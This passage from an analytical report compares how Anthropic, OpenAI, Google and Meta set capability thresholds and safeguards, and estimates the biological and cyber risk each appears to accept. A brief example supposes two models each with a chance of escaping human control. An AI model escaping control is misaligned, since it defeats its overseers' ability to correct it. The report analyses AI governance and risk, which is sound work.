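OpenAI has the most detailed clause of this kind. Besides announcing the change and staying more protective than the other developer, it must rigorously confirm that the other developer's system is as dangerous and as poorly protected as it believes. It must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and share information to show that it is still more protective.

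Safeguards only slightly stronger than a careless rival's may not provide much protection. Suppose 100 people attempt attacks each year, half of them with OpenAI's model and half with a rival's. OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of the attempts made with its model, and the rival's stop 40%, so 32 or 33 attacks succeed. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards until they stopped only 41%, they would still be more protective than the rival's, but about 60 attacks would succeed. OpenAI's clause rules this out if OpenAI knows the numbers. But if OpenAI wrongly assumed that every attacker had already moved to the rival's model, it would expect no increase in successful attacks.

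Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold for misuse not to increase. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition seems the least likely to hold, since two models often have different strengths.

A company can't easily check whether a rival's model is as dangerous and as poorly protected as it seems. Even with complete access to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was unsure whether the model had reached a threshold. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret, and other safeguards don't show up in a model's answers.

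The argument is even weaker for loss of control, because another dangerous model adds a new source of risk instead of replacing an existing one. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one will is almost 2%. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, also grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

Small increases can accumulate too. Suppose four companies take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each relaxation raises the industry's total risk by 10%, which the company considers too small to matter. After three rounds, total risk has more than tripled. An analyst who measured each company's tolerance by the risk it added with each decision would conclude that all four were cautious.

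Google sets looser conditions than OpenAI for taking rivals' weaker protections into account, and its framework doesn't require an announcement when it does so. But in September 2025 Google removed a line that might have made its adoption of the framework's protocols depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

Meta has moved away from comparing its models with rivals' models. Under its old "uniquely enable" standard, a model might not count as dangerous if a rival's could do the same thing. A model now counts if it is a material factor in a threat scenario, even if another model would have served just as well. Meta still uses "uniquely enable", but only as one of two ways a model can reach Critical.

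The EU's Code may limit these comparisons for the companies that signed it. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to permit them for security, at least when the other model's weights are freely available. They are less sure whether a company may also use a rival's conduct to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic has rebuilt its policy around the problem of rivals with weaker safeguards. Version 2.2 of the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

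For novel weapons, Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is much stricter than its own plan. It recommends that the industry adopt security of roughly level 4, strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers on the threats. If one of its models crossed the threshold, Anthropic could follow this plan fully and still fall short of what it believes would keep the risk reliably low. The plan is evidence of the risk Anthropic would accept while competitors continue development, and the recommendation is closer to what it would accept if they all agreed to act together.

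Anthropic makes further commitments for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay in the remaining case, where a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, though it says it would strongly consider pausing.

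Anthropic may well be in the remaining case now. It has declared that it met the automated research threshold, and it could hardly have clear evidence that no rival is close, since OpenAI's chief scientist also expects recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic decides to go ahead mainly because rivals would pose the same risk anyway, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If it also considers the industry's absolute risk high, it has to explain in a risk report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'.

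## Estimating the likelihood of harm each company appears to accept

No company publishes the probability of harm it would accept, so an analyst has to use probabilities from outside forecasters. Biological weapons are the best hazard to start with, because several groups have estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with and without help from AI. The result is an estimate of the risk a company accepted as outsiders see it, and the company may have believed the risk was much smaller or larger.

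### Bracketing the trigger

The analyst starts with two AI models: the last one a company released without its extra biological safeguards, and the first one it released with them. In the ceiling model, the earlier release suggests that the company accepted at least as much risk as it thought that release posed. The later release suggests that releasing that AI model without the safeguards would have posed more risk than the company accepts.

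| Company | Last release without the extra safeguards | First release with them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear; earlier Gemini models had not set off the alert | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reached only the alert |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have usable brackets. An alert doesn't show that Google thought the unprotected risk was too high.

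The upper limits are also less reliable than the lower ones, because Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards as a precaution. If a company follows the cost model, adding safeguards shows only that it thought they were worth the cost.

### Attaching outside probabilities

The best-known estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The institute asked them to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

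The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. Most respondents didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested OpenAI's o3, it already matched a group of top virologists.

o3 is the model at the lower end of OpenAI's bracket. Its added risk is 1.2 percentage points, and 1.2% of 100,000 deaths is 1,200. OpenAI therefore appears to have accepted at least 1,200 expected deaths a year when it released o3 without its High safeguards.

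This conclusion is much too strong. The experts were imagining a world in which some AI had passed the test by early 2026, years earlier than they expected. Such a world would probably also have faster AI progress and more companies with capable models, so part of the 1.2 points is not due to o3. OpenAI also rated o3 below High, which suggests its staff thought the added risk was smaller.

The nonprofit Active Site has now directly tested how much models of that generation help in a laboratory. In its randomized trial, described by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had several AI models from the summer of 2025, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Of those with only the internet,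 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI.

If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly five people compared with four. The trial therefore can't rule out a real benefit from AI of around six percentage points, but it doesn't support the idea that these models made novices several times more dangerous.

Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results came out and 65 of them again afterwards. This time the question was about a deliberate or accidental human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The table gives the median answers.

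| What the forecasters knew or assumed | Median probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Before the trial results | 0.3% |
| After the trial results | 0.2% |
| A repeat of the trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| A repeat of the trial finds 50% success with AI | 1.3% |

The forecasts varied widely around the medians. Before seeing the results, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, so even the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. Their estimates converged considerably after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

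Experts also expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. The median forecaster in the second survey predicted that 27% of the group with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists' predictions were the furthest off, with a median of 40%.

The virology test and the trial therefore lead to very different lower limits for OpenAI. An analyst who relies on the test would conclude that OpenAI accepted up to 1,200 expected deaths a year by releasing o3, while one who relies on the trial might put the figure near zero. Neither analyst has a comparable estimate for Claude Sonnet 4, so neither can put a number on Anthropic's lower limit.

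### Estimating the risk at the written threshold

Another approach is to estimate the risk from any model that has the capabilities the threshold describes, rather than from particular models. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for one route to disaster, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic.

Righetti assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in STEM to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them write satisfactory attack plans. This is close to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, but Righetti chose the 10% himself because none of the companies gives a figure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that the phrase "meaningful uplift" is too vague to enforce consistently.

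Righetti's model multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with each level of training
2. the share of them who could make the virus
3. the share who could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20%
6. the number of deaths if it does, for which his central figure is 2.5 million

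With AI, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. His figures imply a competent attempt roughly once a century without AI and once every 20 years with it. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The least certain of the six is how many people would try. Past attempts to use unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 per million science graduates a year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents suggests 0.1 per million. Public records may miss most cases. They show about one ricin incident every three years in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin. Testing an AI model more thoroughly wouldn't resolve this uncertainty.

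Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The median reviewer thought AI would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Among the experts alone, the medians were 5,000 without AI and 7,000 with it, an increase of about 2,000 deaths a year, or a sixth of Righetti's 12,000.

### Multiplying by severity

Righetti estimates the added probability of an epidemic at about 1 percentage point a year, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 10. His range for deaths in such an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths at the low, central and high values gives the following expected deaths per year.

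| Added yearly probability | 100,000 deaths | 2.5 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |

The middle cell is about twice Righetti's own estimate of 12,000 added deaths. He draws each quantity at random from its range many times and takes the median of the results, which needn't equal the product of the central values. The corners of the table are less likely than they look, since the extreme values would have to occur together. His simulation gives a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 total expected deaths a year with AI, so the top of the range is still about 250 times the bottom.

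These figures are the deaths to expect if a company released a model at the threshold without extra safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI say they won't do that, so the figures are rough upper limits on the harm they accept, and only if the risk is their reason for not doing it.

An analyst can use the Forecasting Research Institute's survey to estimate how much risk remains after safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if models were also protected against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Since the baseline was 0.3%, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about 89%. The same reduction in Righetti's central estimate would leave around 1,300 added deaths a year. But AI companies can't pass screening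 laws, so their own safeguards would presumably remove less.

### Comparing the experts' disagreement with the companies' differences

Experts disagree by far more than any difference in risk we can find between Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI's High level requires only that novices can make a weapon, while Anthropic's threshold also includes using it. To roughly approximate OpenAI's threshold, we can raise the share of science graduates who could make a virus in Righetti's model from 1% to 11% and leave the other inputs unchanged. Multiplying his central figures then gives an added risk of about 0.4 percentage points a year.

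His full scenario gives about 1.2 points by the same crude method, because it also assumes that AI helps trained biologists and people without degrees, and that more people try once success is easier. The wording of the two thresholds might therefore account for a threefold difference in risk, whereas the middle half of the forecasters' estimates spanned a factor of 200.

The brackets don't show a larger difference. Opus 4, o3 and ChatGPT agent were released within months of one another, and an analyst has no reason to assign them different probabilities without a common biology test. The evidence would fit a tolerance of 1,000 expected deaths for Anthropic and 3,000 for OpenAI, or the reverse.

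### Limits proposed for AI

If the companies had agreed to a numerical limit, we could at least check whether these estimates exceed it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies define such limits as a likelihood and a severity of harm, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those capability thresholds. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

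Koessler and colleagues explain how to choose a risk limit but leave the number to companies and, ideally, regulators. Whoever sets it has to weigh the benefits of AI against its harms, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and weigh the risk of being too strict against the risk of being too lenient. The limit also depends on which hazards it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards in a rocket launch, and later replaced the separate limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Righetti's model covers only one kind of biological attack, so the risk it estimates should take up only part of the total a company allows.

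Later writers have mostly asked for numbers without supplying them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends eventually defining risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, and observes that developers now define theirs implicitly, through their choice of safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which gives the industry's view, says that its risk estimates are more qualitative than those in established fields and that the numbers it does have often come from consulting experts.

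In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common minimum thresholds from expected harm. They concluded that the evidence for biology was too limited to support any number.

### Limits from nuclear power, aviation and transport

Other industries do set numerical limits on risk, which Koessler and colleagues collected. Some limits apply to the risk to one person, and others to accidents that kill many people at once. Righetti's estimate looks very different depending on which kind of limit it is compared with.

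The British nuclear industry considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, 12,000 added deaths a year would give each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 670,000, only slightly above the broadly acceptable level.

For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a yearly probability is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 under the British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and above 1 in a billion under the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The table compares these limits with Righetti's added probabilities.

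| Added yearly probability of an epidemic | Multiple of the British limit | Multiple of the Swiss limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 million |
| Central: 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 million |
| High: 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 million |

Even the low estimate is above both limits, and an epidemic in his model kills at least 10,000 people, not 1,000. On this comparison, a company that released a model at the threshold without extra safeguards would be taking a risk that neither regulator would allow. But the British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so an analyst could make the same company look moderately or extremely reckless by choosing one or the other.

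Aviation is harder to compare with AI. Under American guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If people used an AI model for a billion hours a year, the same hourly limit would allow one catastrophe a year. Almost all of those hours would be harmless, so hours of use are a poor measure of exposure to an attack.

These industries also have much better evidence. Engineers can test components and count failures, whereas nobody has a record of AI-assisted epidemics. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that American nuclear regulators use expert judgement too, but those experts have seen the kinds of failure they are estimating, such as a valve sticking.

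### Trying the same method for cyberattack

Cyberattacks are common, so there should be more data on them, and Anterola and colleagues do produce a numerical estimate for this hazard. They multiply the yearly number of attacks of each kind by the probability of success and the harm per success, then compare the totals with and without AI.

For an attack with several stages, the estimated chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, so small changes in those chances can greatly change the result. If an attack has five stages and a criminal has a 50% chance at each, about 3% of attempts succeed. If AI raises each chance to 70%, about 17% succeed.

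"Inferring AI Developers' Risk Tolerances by Comparing Their Capability Thresholds" starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It calculates that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion a year in harm unless attackers' effective access fell to about 1.5% of normal. This implies that ordinary public access would add around $67 billion a year.

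If we scale that figure to the ends of the baseline range, public access would add between $13 billion and $133 billion. Even the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024 would give about $2.2 billion. So on these assumptions the added harm is above $1 billion whichever baseline the analyst chooses. (The $1 billion comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, so the comparison with a yearly total is loose.)

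The weakest part of this estimate is its assumptions. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as their own illustrative estimates. For one important type of attacker, they take the probability of completing each stage from a ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). That scenario is the only one of the work's nine for which human experts estimated AI's effect. The UK AI Security Institute's simulation tests the takeover of a whole network, not ransomware. Anterola and colleagues also report a later evaluation in which Mythos Preview completed that simulation 6 times out of 10, twice as often as in April.

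The method can't compare OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, because we don't know how much access attackers still had in each case. If attackers had 1% of their normal access to Mythos Preview, it would add about $0.7 billion a year in harm, and if they had 3%, about $2 billion. Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on this point, and that measuring attackers' access would require audits of customer checks, monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks.

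Their calculation also doesn't cover OpenAI's Critical level. They calibrated it to Mythos Preview, and a model that finds new flaws in many hardened systems could change how often attacks occur and how much damage each does. An analyst who extended the same curve to Astra would be guessing at all three quantities in the formula.

### What survives the uncertainty

Forecasters who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree about which of two models is more dangerous, so some rankings don't depend on whose forecast is used. Suppose one forecaster thinks that a model at OpenAI's High level adds a 0.01% yearly risk of an epidemic and a model at Anthropic's threshold adds 0.03%, while another thinks the figures are 1% and 3%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both put more risk at Anthropic's threshold. A model that meets Anthropic's threshold as written would almost always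 meet OpenAI's too, so anyone who thinks that more capable models are riskier should put at least as much unprotected risk at Anthropic's.

That order applies only to the texts, not to the companies' actual triggers or to the risks they accept once safeguards are in place.

We can also still put some bounds on a company's risk tolerance. Even at the low end of Righetti's 90% range, releasing a model at the threshold without safeguards adds more risk than the British limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people. If a company knowingly did this and agreed with even his lowest estimate, we could conclude that its tolerance was above that limit. The bounds are much looser for actual releases. OpenAI accepted whatever risk it believed o3 posed, but outside estimates of that risk range from almost nothing to 1,200 expected deaths a year, even with the death toll fixed at 100,000.

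## Checking whether an inferred difference in tolerance is real

In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Google now recommends a security level for models with dangerous biological weapons capabilities that adds measures against insiders. This difference could mean that Google accepts less risk of theft than Anthropic does, but companies with the same risk tolerance can also write different rules for other reasons, so an analyst has to check those reasons first.

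### Different beliefs about the same danger

Anthropic based the change on a belief that so few employees could steal a model that they don't significantly affect the risk, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical essay from 2025, argues that the exclusion probably covers many people, and that outsiders can usually get the same access by hacking one of those people.

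Suppose 50 employees have access to a model's weights, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of stealing them. The yearly chance of a theft is then about 5%. If outsiders also have a 1-in-100 chance per year of hacking each employee, it rises to about 42%. Two people could agree to accept a 10% chance of theft and still disagree about whether to exclude insiders.

New evidence can help distinguish differences in belief from differences in tolerance. If two companies differ only in their beliefs, their rules should become more similar as they learn the same facts, whereas a difference in tolerance should remain. This is hard to test in biology. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Publishing each company's own answers to the questions that outside forecasters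 have already answered would be quicker than waiting for such evidence.

A defender of the original inference could reply that a company's beliefs may depend partly on its tolerance, since a company that accepts more risk may also look for it less carefully. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare them. For biology, this reply is more convincing than arguing that the companies' beliefs must be similar because they read the same research. Even the middle half of one group's biology forecasts spanned a factor of 200.

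### Different standards of proof

Two companies can agree about a danger and still act at different times if one of them wants more evidence that a model has reached the threshold. Suppose both companies estimate that four successive models have a 5%, 20%, 40% and 90% chance of having reached it. Company A adds safeguards once it can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, which it takes to mean a chance above 10%, so it acts on the second model. Company B waits until a model has probably reached the threshold, so it acts on the fourth. If a new model arrives every six months, the companies act a year apart even though their written thresholds are the same.

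Anthropic moved toward Company A's approach in October 2024, when it stopped relying on prespecified tests and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. By 2026, its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and added safeguards there, whereas a company that waited for proof of high risk would not have.

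A company can also change its standard of proof without changing its framework. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI claimed that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities, but hadn't shown it. By August 2025, all three companies said their most powerful models might have such capabilities. If the essay is right, part of the apparent jump in capability between those models and their successors was a change in how much evidence the companies wanted before calling a model safe. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and that this slows its releases, a change that an analyst comparing only editions of the Preparedness Framework would have missed.

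To test whether companies' standards of proof differ, an outside body could give evaluators from several companies the same results for one model and the same threshold wording, then ask whether the model had reached the threshold. If the evaluators disagreed, their standards of proof would probably differ.

If both companies have equally good tests, the standard of proof is part of a company's tolerance, since Company B knowingly releases a model that has a 40% chance of being dangerous. Otherwise, a company may act early because its tests are weak rather than because it is cautious.

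### Vague wording

Some thresholds have little definite meaning until somebody applies them. In its first framework, Meta (2025) admitted that the science of evaluation couldn't yet measure uplift definitively, so senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. Anthropic assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons shows that a change in wording can be misleading. Until February 2026, it covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive they had to be. It now covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Read literally, the threshold has become harder to reach. But Anthropic continued to treat its leading models as having reached it, and Williams and Freund found that the new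 policy lowered none of the existing protections. The added words probably describe how Anthropic's staff already interpreted the threshold.

An analyst could measure how much the wording matters by writing descriptions of ten imaginary models and asking two groups of specialists to classify them, one using OpenAI's threshold text and the other using Anthropic's. If specialists using the same text disagreed about four of the models, but the two groups' majority classifications differed on only one, the difference in wording would explain very little of the variation in classifications.

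The method's defenders can answer that a company's decisions gradually establish what its words mean, as court rulings do for a law, but this works only if some of the decisions are close calls. Anthropic has applied its known-weapons threshold many times since Claude Opus 4, but most of its later flagship models were more capable than Opus 4, so those decisions add little information about where the threshold lies.

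### Costs, products and open weights

A company's products affect which safeguards it can use. Meta wrote its 2025 framework when it planned to keep publishing its model weights, and publishing weights rules out many of the safeguards available to a company that runs its models itself.

Suppose two companies follow the ceiling model and both accept an expected loss of $50 million a year. One publishes its models' weights, and its safeguards remove none of the risk, so it has to withhold any model whose expected loss is above $50 million. The other runs its models on its own computers, with safeguards that remove 90% of the risk, so it can release models whose expected loss without safeguards is up to $500 million. The first company's rule is "do not release" and the second's is "release with safeguards", but they accept the same risk.

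Cost may also explain why Anthropic plans weaker security for its future models than it recommends to the industry. Anthropic says that it could add its ASL-3 protections on its own at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cites RAND's judgement that level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

One of Anthropic's newer commitments provides a way to test this. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. Suppose a rival achieved level 4 security at a cost Anthropic could afford. If Anthropic then did the same, cost had probably been the obstacle. If it didn't, the analyst would have more reason to suspect a difference in tolerance or belief.

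The people at risk may not care why a company left out a safeguard, since the remaining danger is the same. An analyst can reasonably say that such a company accepts more risk, as long as the analyst doesn't also claim that it cares less about those people.

### Legal drafting

Because SB 53 holds companies to the frameworks they publish, a precise promise can create legal liability, so a company may choose vaguer wording on its lawyers' advice. The EU's Code of Practice requires a risk tier above the model's current level, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one, even if its views about acceptable risk haven't changed.

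OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025, before California passed SB 53, so complying with that law can't explain the wording of its High and Critical levels. Anthropic and Meta rewrote their frameworks in 2026, after the law passed, so legal advice might explain some of their new wording.

An analyst can avoid the problem by concentrating on what companies promise beyond their legal duties. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal compliance documents, partly to focus the policy on the risks it considers most important. The policy is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than those documents are, though Anthropic still has reason to be careful about what it promises in the policy.

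### Copying between frameworks

If companies copy from one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence of their risk tolerances than it seems. Anthropic hoped that publishing its policy would encourage others to introduce similar ones, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months.

OpenAI later borrowed criteria from Meta. Meta's 2025 framework covered outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI credits Meta for part of the list, and is very unlikely to have arrived at "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable" independently.

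Suppose a company has an 80% chance of writing a threshold about novices if it regards untrained people as the main danger, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. If four companies write such thresholds independently, that result is 16 times as likely if they all hold this view as if none does. If three of them copied the fourth, it is only twice as likely.

Unusual shared phrases are the best sign of copying. Companies that face the same danger may well arrive at the same idea, but they are less likely to express it in the same words.

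A company that disagreed with a rule could have left it out, so copied text is still some evidence of the company's views, but the changes it makes to that text are stronger evidence. OpenAI added "measurable" to Meta's list, so a danger that nobody can yet test for may fall outside OpenAI's tracked categories. The addition seems to reflect OpenAI's own view of what a framework should cover.

### What the revisions show

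Comparing two versions of the same company's framework removes some of the differences between companies. But the company's beliefs, costs and products may have changed between versions.

Meta's change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" is smaller than it sounds. Meta used "uniquely enable" in its general description of the 2025 thresholds, but its detailed table applied that test only to the Critical threshold. A model reached the High threshold if it gave "significant uplift" toward a threat scenario, a standard that isn't obviously harder to meet than "substantially contribute".

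The break-in scenario changed more. To reach the threshold in 2025, a model had to automate a complete attack on a fully patched corporate network that followed the best available security practices. Now the network needs only typical security, and the model doesn't have to do everything itself. Under the current wording, weaker models can reach the threshold.

Meta's lower threshold could reflect either a lower tolerance for risk or a change in how it can release models. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) applies the company's framework to open and closed models and describes product-level safeguards. Since Meta can now release a High model with safeguards instead of withholding it, a lower threshold restricts it less. An analyst would learn more by checking whether Meta holds models with published weights to a stricter limit than models it runs itself, as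 the ceiling model predicts.

OpenAI probably didn't change its risk tolerance when it removed its Low and Medium levels. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was already willing to release models rated Medium, and that its old framework required safeguards to reduce a High model's risk to Medium.

But the change removed useful evidence. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI had rated o1-preview and o1-mini Medium because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, so outsiders knew one kind of danger that OpenAI openly accepted. Under version 2, the models would just be below High, and OpenAI has replaced Medium with the much less specific requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

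OpenAI's threshold for AI research is more likely to reflect a real change. Under the old framework, a model was Critical if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. The new level requires a superhuman research scientist or a sustained fivefold acceleration. A model could easily meet the old description without meeting the new one.

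OpenAI may have decided that autonomous research was less dangerous than it had thought, or it may have wanted to avoid a threshold that its models would soon reach. thezvi also points out that OpenAI measures the High level for self-improvement against 2024, when its researchers already had considerable help from AI. With a 2021 baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biology, its models would have been very close to High by April 2025. The 2024 baseline was convenient for OpenAI, but that doesn't prove OpenAI chose it for that reason.

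Google's tracked levels look more like a change in how it sorts risks than a change in its risk tolerance. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google sharpened its Critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026, Google added the tracked levels to find less extreme risks sooner. It was already applying some safeguards before models reached a Critical level, so the new levels may partly describe its existing practice.

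The higher security level is stronger evidence that Google now accepts less risk. In 2025, Google said it had implemented level 2 security, as its framework recommended, for a model that might have dangerous biological capabilities. The current framework recommends level 2+. The wording of the biological threshold is the same in versions 3.0 and 3.1. If Google follows its recommendation, a model that reaches that threshold is less likely to be stolen than before. Google might have raised the level because it lowered its tolerance, learned more about thieves, or found better security cheaper to provide.

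### Whether Anthropic became more tolerant in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is the hardest revision to interpret. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". The new policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic also removed an AI research threshold, which a model would have reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. That threshold would have required an affirmative case that the risks from misaligned AI were acceptable.

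Read literally, Anthropic's rewritten policy allows it to take risks that it had promised to refuse. Williams and Freund think this makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and an earlier clause let it weaken its safeguards if rivals had weaker ones, so they came to see the rewrite more favorably. In their view, it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep.

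Anthropic's stated reasons mostly concern what its rivals would do and what stronger safeguards would cost, not how much risk it is willing to accept. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain why it stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons, though it may have decided that these weapons were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The company's later conduct suggests the opposite. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic slowed its development of new models by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would last until January and could continue if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress. He also said that the delay wasn't a response to any incident and that more than 100 additional people would move to safety work.

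An analyst who read only the texts would conclude that Anthropic became more tolerant of risk in February, while one who watched its conduct might conclude that it had become less tolerant by the end of the year. Both could be wrong, because Anthropic's risk tolerance may have stayed the same while it came to believe that its models were becoming dangerous faster.

thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a public exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions that seemed inconsistent with Anthropic's concern about AI risk, including the new policy, huge deals for computing power, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei answered with a list of costly precautions, such as delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering biological requests. He acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Neither list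 can settle how much risk Anthropic tolerates, because Anthropic took the actions on both lists.

If revisions are rare, their timing can help show whether a company changed its standard because its beliefs changed or because the old standard was inconvenient. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* presumes that Anthropic excluded insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, only eight days before first applying it, because it couldn't meet the old version. The timing makes that suspicion reasonable, although a company preparing to apply a standard may also discover that part of it is unnecessary. From February to July 2026, Anthropic never went more than 43 days between revisions. Any model it released in that period came within 43 days of a revision, so that proximity is very weak evidence about why Anthropic made the change.

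### What the method does well

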